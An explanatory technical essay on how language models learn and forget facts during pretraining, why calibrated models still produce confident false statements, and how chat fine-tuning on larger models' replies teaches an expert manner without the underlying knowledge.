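These models were trained only on biographies, whereas in ordinary pretraining a fact appears only occasionally among billions of unrelated tokens. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) recreated the ordinary situation. (This is not the team of Chang, Tu and Bergen, who measured learning curves.) They had GPT-4 write 120 passages on invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and inserted them into the pretraining data of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo-2.

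The researchers resumed training from checkpoints of models with one billion and seven billion parameters, using the original training text, and inserted passages every 100 steps. A third of the passages appeared ten times word for word, a third ten times in different wordings, and a third only once. For each passage, 15 fill-in-the-blank tests measured the log probability the model assigned to the right answer. Some tests repeated a sentence from the passage, some paraphrased one, and some required combining several sentences.

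Effectivity is how much one exposure raises the log probability of the answer:

$$\mathcal{E}(q,i) = \ell(q;\theta_{\text{peak},i}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{before},i})$$

Here $\ell$ is the log probability of the answer to test q, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The formula takes the highest value of $\ell$ within 50 steps of the i-th exposure and subtracts the value just before that exposure. The peak comes slightly after the exposure because each update includes part of the previous ones.

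Retainability is the fraction of the total gain that remains t steps after the final peak:

$$\mathcal{R}(q,t) = \frac{\ell(q;\theta_{\text{peak}+t}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{start}})}{\ell(q;\theta_{\text{peak}}) - \ell(q;\theta_{\text{start}})}$$

where "start" is the moment before the first exposure. A value of 1 means that the model has kept the whole gain, and 0 means that it has lost all of it.

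The log probability jumped after every exposure and then gradually fell. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger jumps than rewording it, but the model also forgot faster, and by step 2,000 the two methods had produced similar gains.

Each exposure raised the log probability more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. However, a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on about 170 billion. Chang, Park and colleagues conclude that longer training adds knowledge by exposing a model to more facts more often, not by making it learn them faster.

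The earliest 1-billion-parameter checkpoint behaved differently. Its log probabilities varied so much that the researchers could not fit a forgetting curve to most of its results. They suggest that a model needs some amount of pretraining before it can learn facts stably, and that a smaller model may need more. This was only one checkpoint, so a temporary disturbance might have caused the variation. But it had already trained on 168 billion tokens, 15 times as many as the $100 nanochat trains on in total, and the researchers did not test any earlier checkpoints.

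### Why a rare fact may never stick

At the other checkpoints, forgetting followed a simple rule. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure removed a roughly constant fraction of the original gain:

$$\mathcal{R}(t_2) - \mathcal{R}(t_1) \approx -a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The constant a was mostly between 0.15 and 0.25. If a fact comes up so rarely that the model loses the whole gain before the next exposure, the gains can't accumulate. Chang, Park and colleagues use the term "learnability threshold" for the longest gap between exposures that still lets gains accumulate.

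Suppose the right answer starts with a log probability of −9, about 1 in 8,000, which must rise to −1, or 37%, for the model to have a good chance of giving it. Suppose also that each exposure adds 1 to the log probability, that a is 0.25, and that the gains from separate exposures fade independently and add up.

| Steps between exposures | Share of a gain left at the next exposure | Highest probability reached |
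|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 37% at the 32nd exposure, and still rising |
| 1,000 | 25% | 1 in 1,300 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 1 in 3,000 |

If the fact appears every 100 steps, the model learns it in about 3,100 steps. If it appears every 1,000 steps, old gains soon fade as fast as new ones arrive, so more training on the same mix of text would not help. Even after a thousand exposures, the probability would be 1 in 1,300.

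Curves fitted to the middle checkpoints imply that the larger model would completely forget paraphrased facts after about 87 billion tokens, and the smaller one after about 22 billion. These figures are extrapolations, since the researchers followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. When they cut the batch size to a sixteenth, the estimate for the larger model fell to about 2.5 billion tokens. Hobbyists often use small batches (Thomas's were smaller still), so their models may forget rare facts especially quickly.

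The study measured log probabilities rather than written answers, so it did not directly show a model failing to state a rare fact. *LMEnt* (2025) tested whether models could answer questions and tracked mentions of the subjects and answers in the training text. Within each 20,000-step interval, the models learned some facts and forgot others, and they recalled frequent facts better.

### How much a model can hold

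A model might also lack a fact because it doesn't have the capacity to store it. Researchers measure this capacity in bits. Storing which of 200 equally likely universities a person attended takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and storing all six attributes of one of Zucchet's invented people takes about 59 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of many sizes on similar biographies of up to 20 million people. They then calculated how many bits each model must have stored to predict the answers as well as it did. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after training on each fact 100 times.

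The estimate of 2 bits per parameter assumes that the training text contains only useful facts. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the model's capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. Repeating each fact 1,000 times nearly made up for the junk. With only 100 exposures, putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The estimate also assumes random facts, so the model could not save space by deriving one from another. The figure depends on how precisely the parameters are stored. Compressing them to 8 bits each did not reduce capacity, but compressing them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

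Later estimates differ. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-family models, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises the evidence as 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 when models memorised random labels, but describes this as the amount stored rather than an upper limit. Morris and colleagues also used random data, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted facts that a model could recall in new wording, so 3.6 is not simply a correction of their figure of 2.

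For Maher's Chinchilla-1, 2 bits per parameter gives an upper bound of

$$73.5 \text{ million} \times 2 = 147 \text{ million bits}$$

or about 18 megabytes, enough for 2.5 million of Zucchet's invented people. At 3.6 bits it would be 33 megabytes. But if the model's lookup tables hold few facts, the 10.6 million parameters in its layers could store only about 21 million bits, or 360,000 people. If the model instead saw each fact 100 times among the same proportion of junk that Allen-Zhu and Li used, the 73.5 million parameters would store under 4 million bits, or about 60,000 people.

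Chinchilla-1 probably had too little training text to fill its capacity for storing facts. If stating a fact takes 20 tokens and learning it takes 100 statements, the model's roughly 570 million tokens of training text could teach at most 285,000 facts, even if the text contained nothing else. At 10 bits per fact, that is about 3 million bits, or 2% of the upper bound on its capacity. Ten passes over the same text would raise this to 20% at best.

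### Room to spare, and still nothing learned

A model with enough capacity to store a fact may still not learn it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies with ordinary web text and trained models of different sizes on the mixture. A model with 70 million parameters, close to the size of Chinchilla-1, learned almost nothing about the people when biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily.

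The small model's accuracy stayed near zero even when the researchers extended training to 512 billion tokens, with biographies making up 20% of the text. Each person appeared about 3,000 times in that training. If the biographies used lists as long as Allen-Zhu and Li's, they contained about 15 million bits, only about a tenth of what a model of this size should be able to store.

Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for capacity. Training uses capacity for whatever reduces the overall loss most. Storing a biography helps only when that person comes up, while the same capacity could improve predictions of patterns common in web text. When each biography is too rare, none is worth storing, but a slight increase in their frequency makes most of them worth storing, which is why the change is so sudden.

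If this is right, the minimum frequency at which a model learns a fact should depend on its size M as

$$f_{\text{min}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

where α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models get larger. Gu and colleagues estimated α + 1 at 1.28 from the web text and measured 1.15 on the biographies, which is reasonably close. At the measured value, a model a tenth as large needs a fact to appear about 14 times as often.

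The theory also predicts that removing some facts can increase the number a model learns. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies. When it was trained on a random quarter of them, so that each appeared more often, it correctly answered 23.5% of the questions about the full set, which was nearly everything it could have learned. Keeping half the biographies raised accuracy to 37.5%, but when 62.5% were kept, each person again appeared less often than the threshold, and accuracy dropped back to nearly zero.

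The number of exposures alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model has learned a fact. In the run on 83,000 people, Zucchet's 44-million-parameter model reached 98% accuracy after seeing each person about 25 times, because no other text competed with the biographies. Gu's larger model still failed after 3,000 exposures.

A model with no capacity left can learn more facts only if it gets more parameters. If it has capacity left but a fact is too rare in its training data, adding parameters or mentioning the fact more often would help, but training longer on the same data mixture would not. Training longer does help if the fact is common enough and the run ended too early. An undertrained model could probably learn many of its missing facts this way, but perhaps not the rarest ones.

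### Changing the text to see what sticks

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) tested real facts by changing the text a model trains on. The researchers found facts that OLMo-2 models with one and seven billion parameters had just learned, such as that Paris is the capital of France. They then went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated that stretch of training on altered text. The models were early in pretraining and had trained on roughly 3 to 13 billion tokens.

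Replacing every document that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", made the models learn fewer of these facts. But their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer. Only replacing every document that mentioned either half stopped the learning completely. This replaced 17% to 44% of all documents, yet scores on other facts barely changed, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the result.

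The models must therefore have learned partly from documents that mention only one half of a fact, or from documents they had read earlier. Adding documents with both halves had the opposite effect and made the models learn facts sooner, though again not all of them.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tried this with exam questions, using a search program to find the 1,000 most relevant documents for each question. Replacing these documents cut the smaller model's accuracy on a set of science questions from 89.8% to 48.3%. The first score is so high because both scores cover only questions the model had just learned.

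Chance also affects which questions a model answers correctly. When the researchers repeated part of the training on exactly the same text, the results varied. They attribute this to tiny differences in how the computation was divided among processors. On three sets of questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had just learned, models from the repeated runs answered only 78% to 85% correctly. A wrong answer may therefore depend partly on which of several equivalent runs produced the checkpoint.

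Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, tested the model most like one a hobbyist would train. They trained a 360-million-parameter model on about 7.2 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and inserted 2,048 invented facts into ordinary web text. Each fact appeared, in different wording, in many short documents such as adverts and forum replies. On four-choice questions, accuracy rose from 34% for facts the model had never seen to 96% for the most frequent ones. It rose steeply over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000.

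Gaber's result may differ from Gu's partly because Gaber's facts were much more frequent. A thousand exposures in 7.2 billion tokens is one every 7 million tokens, while each person appeared only once every 170 million tokens in the training of Gu's small model. Gaber's model was also five times as large, and its test involved picking from four options, which is easier than writing the exact answer.

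The same study found that models store facts in a form closely tied to particular tokens. In a model trained on both English and Arabic, reading a fact in one language helped with questions in the other only 0.9% as much as reading it in the language of the questions. The researchers also trained a model on two copies of English that used separate sets of tokens, and a fact learned in one copy did not help with questions in the other at all.

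The variety of wording in training also affects how well a model can use a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports fine-tuning a finished 4-billion-parameter model on new facts. Training on varied restatements improved the model's ability to apply a fact or combine it with others, but repeating the same statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not. A model may therefore complete a familiar sentence correctly and still fail a question about the same fact.

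### From invented facts to real ones

Real facts differ from invented ones mainly in being connected to each other. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025), a study of models trained on Wikipedia, notes that a model can often use related text to guess a fact it has never read. For example, a real person's surname may suggest their nationality, but surnames in Zucchet's synthetic biographies give no clues. Synthetic experiments may therefore overstate how many exposures a model needs to answer correctly, and a right answer about a real fact is weaker evidence that the model knows it than a right answer about an invented one.

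Counts from real text can overstate how often a model sees a fact. Researchers often count how many times a subject appears, but many mentions of Luxembourg don't include its currency. Gaber and colleagues think this may explain why studies of natural text have found much slower learning. Luxembourg would appear about 12,000 times in 7.2 billion tokens of OLMo-2's training text, so one mention in twelve would have to include its currency for the model to see that fact 1,000 times.

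The link between model size and fact frequency seems to hold for real facts. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 model families on 14,000 questions about subjects with Wikipedia articles, using page views to estimate how often each subject appears in training text. Larger models could answer questions about less popular subjects, roughly as the theory predicts. But page views are only a rough substitute for frequency, and the relationship was stronger in some families than in others.

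There is less evidence that the plateau exists in natural text. Zucchet and colleagues expect similar plateaus, but they tested only biographies. Gu and colleagues note that different kinds of real knowledge may have different thresholds, so a model could learn individual facts suddenly while its overall learning curve looks smooth. Real text also mentions some people far more often than others, and this kind of imbalance shortened the plateau in Zucchet's experiments. A real model could therefore become overconfident about obscure people early in training, when it has learned about only a few famous ones, but none of these studies has tested this.

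## Why a model that lacks a fact still states one

Suppose a language model has learned that 100 cities are equally common as birthplaces, but its training text never mentioned a woman called Anna Weiss. When someone asks where she was born, the model gives each city a probability of 1%. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, meaning that answers given a probability of 1% are right 1% of the time. The program then picks a city at random and prints "Anna Weiss was born in Lyon," the same sentence it would print if the model had given Lyon a probability of 99%.

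A model that gives a birthplace a probability of only 1% can still name it instead of writing "I don't know", because a text that begins "Anna Weiss was born in" almost always continues with a place. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a program that uses the same predictions to write whole sentences about people's lunches will mostly write false ones.

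### Sampled guesses and peaked errors

The answer about Anna Weiss sounds confident, but it is a guess sampled from a flat distribution. In a peaked error, the model gives a wrong answer the highest probability, for example by putting 60% on Lyon when she was born in Turin.

When the model spreads its probability over many cities and happens to sample Lyon, the error shows that it has no information about Anna Weiss. The choice of Lyon is uninformative, because sampling again would probably give another city. When the model puts most of its probability on one wrong city, the error has a cause that someone could look for. The training text may have mentioned a different Anna Weiss or repeated a common misconception, or the model may have become overconfident about people it never saw in training, as Zucchet's did.

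Token probabilities show the difference directly, since the most probable city gets 1% in the flat distribution and 60% in the peaked one. (If a city's name takes several tokens, their probabilities are multiplied.) Anyone who can't see the probabilities can ask the question repeatedly. In ten runs, the model with the flat distribution would name nine or ten different cities, while the one with the peaked distribution would name Lyon about six times. This works only if the program draws tokens at random. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, so even an almost flat distribution gives the same city every time.

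In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. These answers look like sampled guesses, though three runs are too few to be sure. A model with a 50% chance of giving one particular date would still give three different dates about half the time. In ten runs, it would give that date more than once about 99% of the time.

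### Why writing is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues asked whether training would produce such errors even if the training text contained none. They compared writing with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid. For example, a model that can't tell correct birthdays from incorrect ones will get some wrong when it writes them.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assumes that the training data contains only valid texts. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text it writes belongs to E.

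In the judging task, half of the examples are valid texts drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can do this task if its probabilities serve as the verdict. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of examples that the model misjudges is err_iiv, short for "is it valid". The error rate in writing then satisfies

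$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. Take all the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Then δ is the difference between how often the model writes one of them and how often one appears in real text.

For one person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and one right one. A model that knows nothing gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects them all. It is right about the wrong dates and wrong about the right one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. Since no date is above the threshold, δ is zero. The bound is

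$$2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364} - 0 = 99.7\%$$

and the model's real error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

The same reasoning applies to many people at once. If a model knows 80% of birthdays for certain and nothing about the rest, it misjudges half of the examples about the unknown 20%. That makes err_iiv 10%, so the bound is just under 20%.

The proof covers the two ways to misjudge a text separately. If the model accepts an erroneous text, it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, but the text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test. So each accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

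If the model rejects valid texts, some share of real text falls below the threshold, and a calibrated model's own output must fall below it equally often. Valid texts can make up at most |V|/|E| of that output, because each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and the rest must be errors.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining should make δ small. If the model writes its high-probability texts more often than they really occur, scaling down their probabilities by a common factor would lower the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to that factor has magnitude δ, so δ is zero once training can no longer reduce the loss by rescaling these probabilities.

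### The share of facts seen once

For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, we can use the training text to estimate how many a model will be unable to judge, a number the bound doesn't give. Suppose the text contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text no longer gives that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, the next birthday statement anyone writes has about a 20% chance of being about a person whose birthday isn't in the text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

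Kalai and Vempala used it to show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The 2025 paper extended this result to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know".

Under the rule, the share of facts seen once helps to estimate the share of people the model has never seen. A perfect memoriser would make its errors about those people and get the facts it had seen once right. The 20% is therefore close to the best case for a calibrated model. Weak models do much worse, because one exposure is rarely enough for them to learn a fact, as Gaber's experiment showed.

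The exact guarantee has some slack in it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. For birthdays with sr at 20% and δ at zero, the guarantee depends heavily on N:

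| Training examples | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | none |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

With little training text, the theorem guarantees nothing, although 20% may still be a good estimate.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the rule in controlled simulations. The error rate started near zero and rose roughly in a straight line with the share of facts seen only once in training. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the models less calibrated and in some cases halved their error rate, as one would expect if better calibration comes with more errors.

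The rule doesn't cover facts that appear many times, such as capital cities, so it can't explain why Chinchilla-1 put Paris in the United States. It also doesn't explain invented book and article references, which Kalai and Vempala note are common even though most publications are mentioned in several places.

Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to poor models, meaning ones that can't represent the distinction between valid and invalid texts or have failed to learn it. Their example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the previous two. It makes the same predictions after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of", because both end in "out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind", so the model gets at least half of these wrong, however much text it trains on.

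This part of the theory probably matters more for small models than the rule about facts seen once. But it is harder to use, because it requires knowing how accurately the best possible model of a given size could classify statements as valid or invalid. Kalai and colleagues don't estimate this for any real language model.

### What escapes the bound

Some models never make errors. Kalai and colleagues give the examples of one that always says "I don't know", one that only copies out training texts, and a lookup table with a calculator that declines every other question. None of these is calibrated. The first has a δ close to 1, because it writes "I don't know" far more often than people do. The result therefore applies to base models trained to predict text, and doesn't make hallucination inevitable for every system. (The same team argues that later training keeps the habit of guessing alive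 because most tests reward it.)

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the problem, because those statements reflect what their writers knew. A model trained on them learns how often people decline to answer, which is different from learning when it lacks the answer itself.

Giving up calibration does not prevent errors either, according to Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*. Working in Kalai and Vempala's original framework, they conclude that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training text will almost certainly produce errors, whether or not it is calibrated. A model could avoid errors only by repeating what it had read.

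That conclusion depends on the strong assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which leaves a model no way to infer new facts from known ones. Real facts are more connected than that, so a real model can do somewhat better than the theory suggests. The theory also ignores mistakes in real training text and the many ways most facts can be worded, both of which should raise the error rate.

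### How one wrong word leads to others

Most answers involve a series of choices, each affecting the next, rather than the single choice in the birthday example. Once the model has wrongly guessed "Lyon" by sampling, it may make a second error, "France", with a token probability of 99%, even though it still has no information about Anna Weiss.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, such as whether 9,677 is a prime number. Both models began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before doing any working. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime, then justified this by stating that 13 × 745 = 9,677. But 9,677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9,685.

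The researchers then asked the models about their false claims in new conversations. GPT-4 recognised 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of these claims. The models probably produced them because the claims fitted the answers already given. However, all the claims were false, so a model that tended to answer "no" would also have scored well. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering reduced the error rate to 30% or less on all three kinds of question.

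A weak model also has trouble continuing its own writing. In pretraining it always predicts from text that people wrote, but in a long answer it predicts mostly from its own output. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that even a model that makes very small errors at each step can get worse over many steps, because it takes its own slightly wrong output as input. An undertrained model makes larger errors and should get worse sooner. This may be why Chinchilla-1 starts to contradict itself after about 50 tokens.

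Drift is only part of the reason why long answers from weak models contain so many errors. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, estimated how often models made false claims at the start of a long answer and how much that rate had risen by the end. Those estimates imply the following rates:

| Model | Type of answer | False claims at the start | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
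| Qwen3-0.6B | Biographies | 97% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | Biographies | 14% | 45% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Other factual topics | 63% | 72% |
| Qwen3-32B | Other factual topics | 11% | 28% |

The bigger model makes far fewer errors at the end of an answer than the smaller one does at the start. Chakrabarti nonetheless concludes that bigger models are less reliable, because their error rates grow by a larger proportion over the course of an answer. The small model's biographies barely get worse because almost everything in them is false from the beginning. Qwen3-0.6B is small but was trained on a great deal of text, so an undertrained model might behave differently.

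A false claim also makes the next claim more likely to be false. In Qwen3-0.6B, the chance of a false claim rises from 74% after a true claim to about 80% after a false one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it rises from 29% to about 50%. Difficult subjects could explain some of this, but the effect remained when Chakrabarti looked only at answers containing both true and false claims.

Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were generating answers. A program compared each model's predictions with a stronger model's and lowered the probability of tokens on which the two disagreed by an unusual amount. This removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. The stronger model helped choose which tokens to avoid, so the result doesn't show that the weaker models could have avoided these errors alone.

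Repeated sampling was worse at catching the later errors. Semantic entropy, a measure of how much repeated answers differ in meaning, was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a series. This fits the Lyon and France example, in which the later error looks more certain than the guess that caused it.

### Errors when no fact is missing

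Chakrabarti presents these findings as an objection to the idea that hallucination is just a gap in knowledge. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested that idea more directly by checking whether models had the facts they needed. They paired similar scientists, wrote a description that fitted both, and added one detail that ruled out one of them. In their example, the description fits both Einstein and Fermi until it adds that the person did not formulate special relativity, which rules out Einstein.

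Four families of commercial models, each with two reasoning settings, answered 2,925 of these questions. When the models saw only the two names and the description, their error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. When the prompt also included both scientists' profiles, no model got more than 3.4% wrong.

The researchers also asked about the deciding facts separately. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the items. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, and these errors made up 61% of its total. A second test asked about 500 everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Each question contained everything the model needed, yet error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

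Hu and colleagues think that strong associations from the training text can override a detail in the question. For example, a model asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash may answer "walk" because the distance is short, even though the car has to be there. The researchers couldn't check this explanation directly, because the companies don't publish their training text. Their results also contradicted the simplest version of the idea, that models favor the more famous name, since the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. They suggest that the associations are more specific, such as between a person and a particular award.

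These errors seem to be mostly peaked. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. This result shows only that wrong answers varied about as much as right ones.

By design, the study excluded errors caused by missing knowledge, so it limits the statistical account rather than refuting it. A weak model lacks so many facts that missing knowledge is often the more likely explanation for its errors. But weak models can also follow misleading associations, as Chan's early checkpoints did when they chose the more famous country instead of the smaller one.

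### Calibration in undertrained models

Kalai's inequality holds for any model, including an undertrained one, because δ accounts for miscalibration. But overconfidence can make δ large, which weakens the guarantee without making the model more accurate. Suppose a model puts 60% on one wrong birthday and spreads the rest evenly over the other dates. Then δ is 0.6, and the inequality guarantees only that the error rate is at least 40%, although the actual rate is 99.9%.

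Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured how calibration changes during training. They used Pythia, a family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and many public checkpoints. They sorted each model's predictions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

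Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in group m, n is the total number of predictions, and acc and conf are the group's accuracy and average confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

Models of every size had a calibration error below 0.1 when predicting the next token of ordinary text. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, this error dropped very early in training and then stayed low, while accuracy kept improving. An undertrained model can therefore be well calibrated on ordinary text. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also reports that calibration error fell during pretraining in models trained on artificial grammars.

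Calibration on facts depended much more on size and training. Zhu and colleagues had the models predict the first token of names in Wikipedia text. Checkpoints from before step 1,000 were almost never right, however confident they were. On MMLU exam questions, models of all sizes scored only slightly better than guessing, but the smaller ones were more confident and so worse calibrated.

A model can be well calibrated overall and badly calibrated on facts because few tokens depend on facts. If 2% of tokens do, being 50 percentage points too confident on all of them adds at most 0.01 to the model's overall calibration error. A low overall calibration error is therefore weak evidence that the model's factual guesses are calibrated.

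These measurements also concern single tokens, while δ concerns whole statements. Kalai and Vempala point out that trigram models are calibrated token by token but still produce mostly gibberish. Zhu's results are therefore only indirect evidence about δ and give no reason to assume it is small for facts early in training. The predictions of Zucchet's model about unfamiliar people were calibrated during its plateau but overconfident soon afterwards, so two nearby checkpoints can produce the same false sentence for different reasons.

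## How chat training teaches the manner of an expert without the knowledge

A base model given "Where was Anna Weiss born?" may continue with more questions, because questions often come in lists. Chat fine-tuning trains it to reply. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining, but on different text, and only some of the tokens count towards the loss.

### What nanochat learns from

Julian Minder's model card *pretraining-priors-d26-sft*, published on Hugging Face in August 2026, describes a nanochat model with 973 million parameters that Minder fine-tuned on nanochat's default mixture of 789,759 conversations.

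| Material | Distinct examples | Times used | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 460,341 | 1 | 58% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 99,842 | 3 | 38% |
| School maths problems | 7,473 | 4 | 4% |

A copy of nanochat's fine-tuning script, *nanochat-train / scripts /chat_sft.py*, also includes 280,000 spelling exercises and 1,000 conversations about the model's own identity. The script gives each token a mask m, which is 1 for the assistant's words and 0 for the user's words and the output of tools. The loss is then

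$$L = -\frac{\sum_t m_t \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position t and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The model reads the user's question, but only its predictions of the reply count.

A much larger model wrote most of those replies. The chats come from a version of SmolTalk, which Hugging Face's *smoltalk / README.md* describes. The core of SmolTalk is 400,000 conversations generated with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which has over 700 times as many parameters as the $100 nanochat.

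This difference in size matters because the large model's replies reflect its own knowledge. Suppose it answers 95 questions out of 100 and declines the other five. A small model that copies this behaviour will also answer about 95, even if it can answer only 20 correctly. To learn when to decline, it would need examples that decline the questions it can't answer correctly. Minder notes that SmolTalk doesn't teach the model to decline anything.

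Fine-tuning also uses far less text than pretraining. Minder's model trained on 7.35 billion tokens in pretraining and about 488 million in fine-tuning, or 6.6% as many. The fine-tuning figure includes the users' words.

The rise in test scores after fine-tuning exaggerates how much knowledge the model gained. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the base model scored 25.1%, about what guessing would give. After 466 steps of fine-tuning, it scored 62.3%. On MMLU, it went from 23.0% to 37.2%. Both tests wrapped every question in chat markers that the base model had never seen. On tests in plain text, the base model did almost as well as GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, so it clearly had some knowledge before fine-tuning.

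Minder therefore attributes most of the gain to learning the format and some to knowledge picked up from the exam questions. An older nanochat script, *nanochat/scripts/mid_train.py*, lists ARC as a source of those questions, so the model had also practised on questions of the same kind.

The original nanochat of October 2025 had two stages of chat training, with 568,000 examples in the first and 21,400 in the second, according to Willison. A copy of its documentation on GitHub shows that during the second stage, MMLU rose from 31.1% to 31.5%, ARC-Easy rose from 35.6% to 38.8%, and ARC-Challenge fell from 28.8% to 28.1%. The second stage was small, but these results suggest that once a model can handle the format, a little more chat training does not make it much more knowledgeable.

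### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training small open models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested how well this worked. The models are old now, but the experiment is still one of the clearest demonstrations that a model can learn an expert's manner without the knowledge behind it.

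The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and Meta's LaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on ChatGPT's answers. They collected these answers from about 50,000 conversations that users had shared online, from a research collection of 27,000 responses, and from 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, so they preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 30% of the time. The 70% includes ties, so it doesn't mean that the workers usually preferred the imitation model. Two identical models that tied on 40% of prompts would also score 70%.

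More imitation data hardly changed these ratings. It did not improve the models' scores on tests of knowledge, programming and general problem solving, and some scores fell. The researchers measured factual recall with Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with short answers, on which ChatGPT scored 31%.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 17% | 20% |
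| Broad mix of ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to narrow factual questions | 22% | 27% |

The drop from 17% to 10% doesn't prove that the 7-billion-parameter model forgot facts. Answers had to match the expected ones exactly, so a model that has learned to write conversational paragraphs may score worse even when it knows the answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect a conflict between the conversational training data and the style of the tests.

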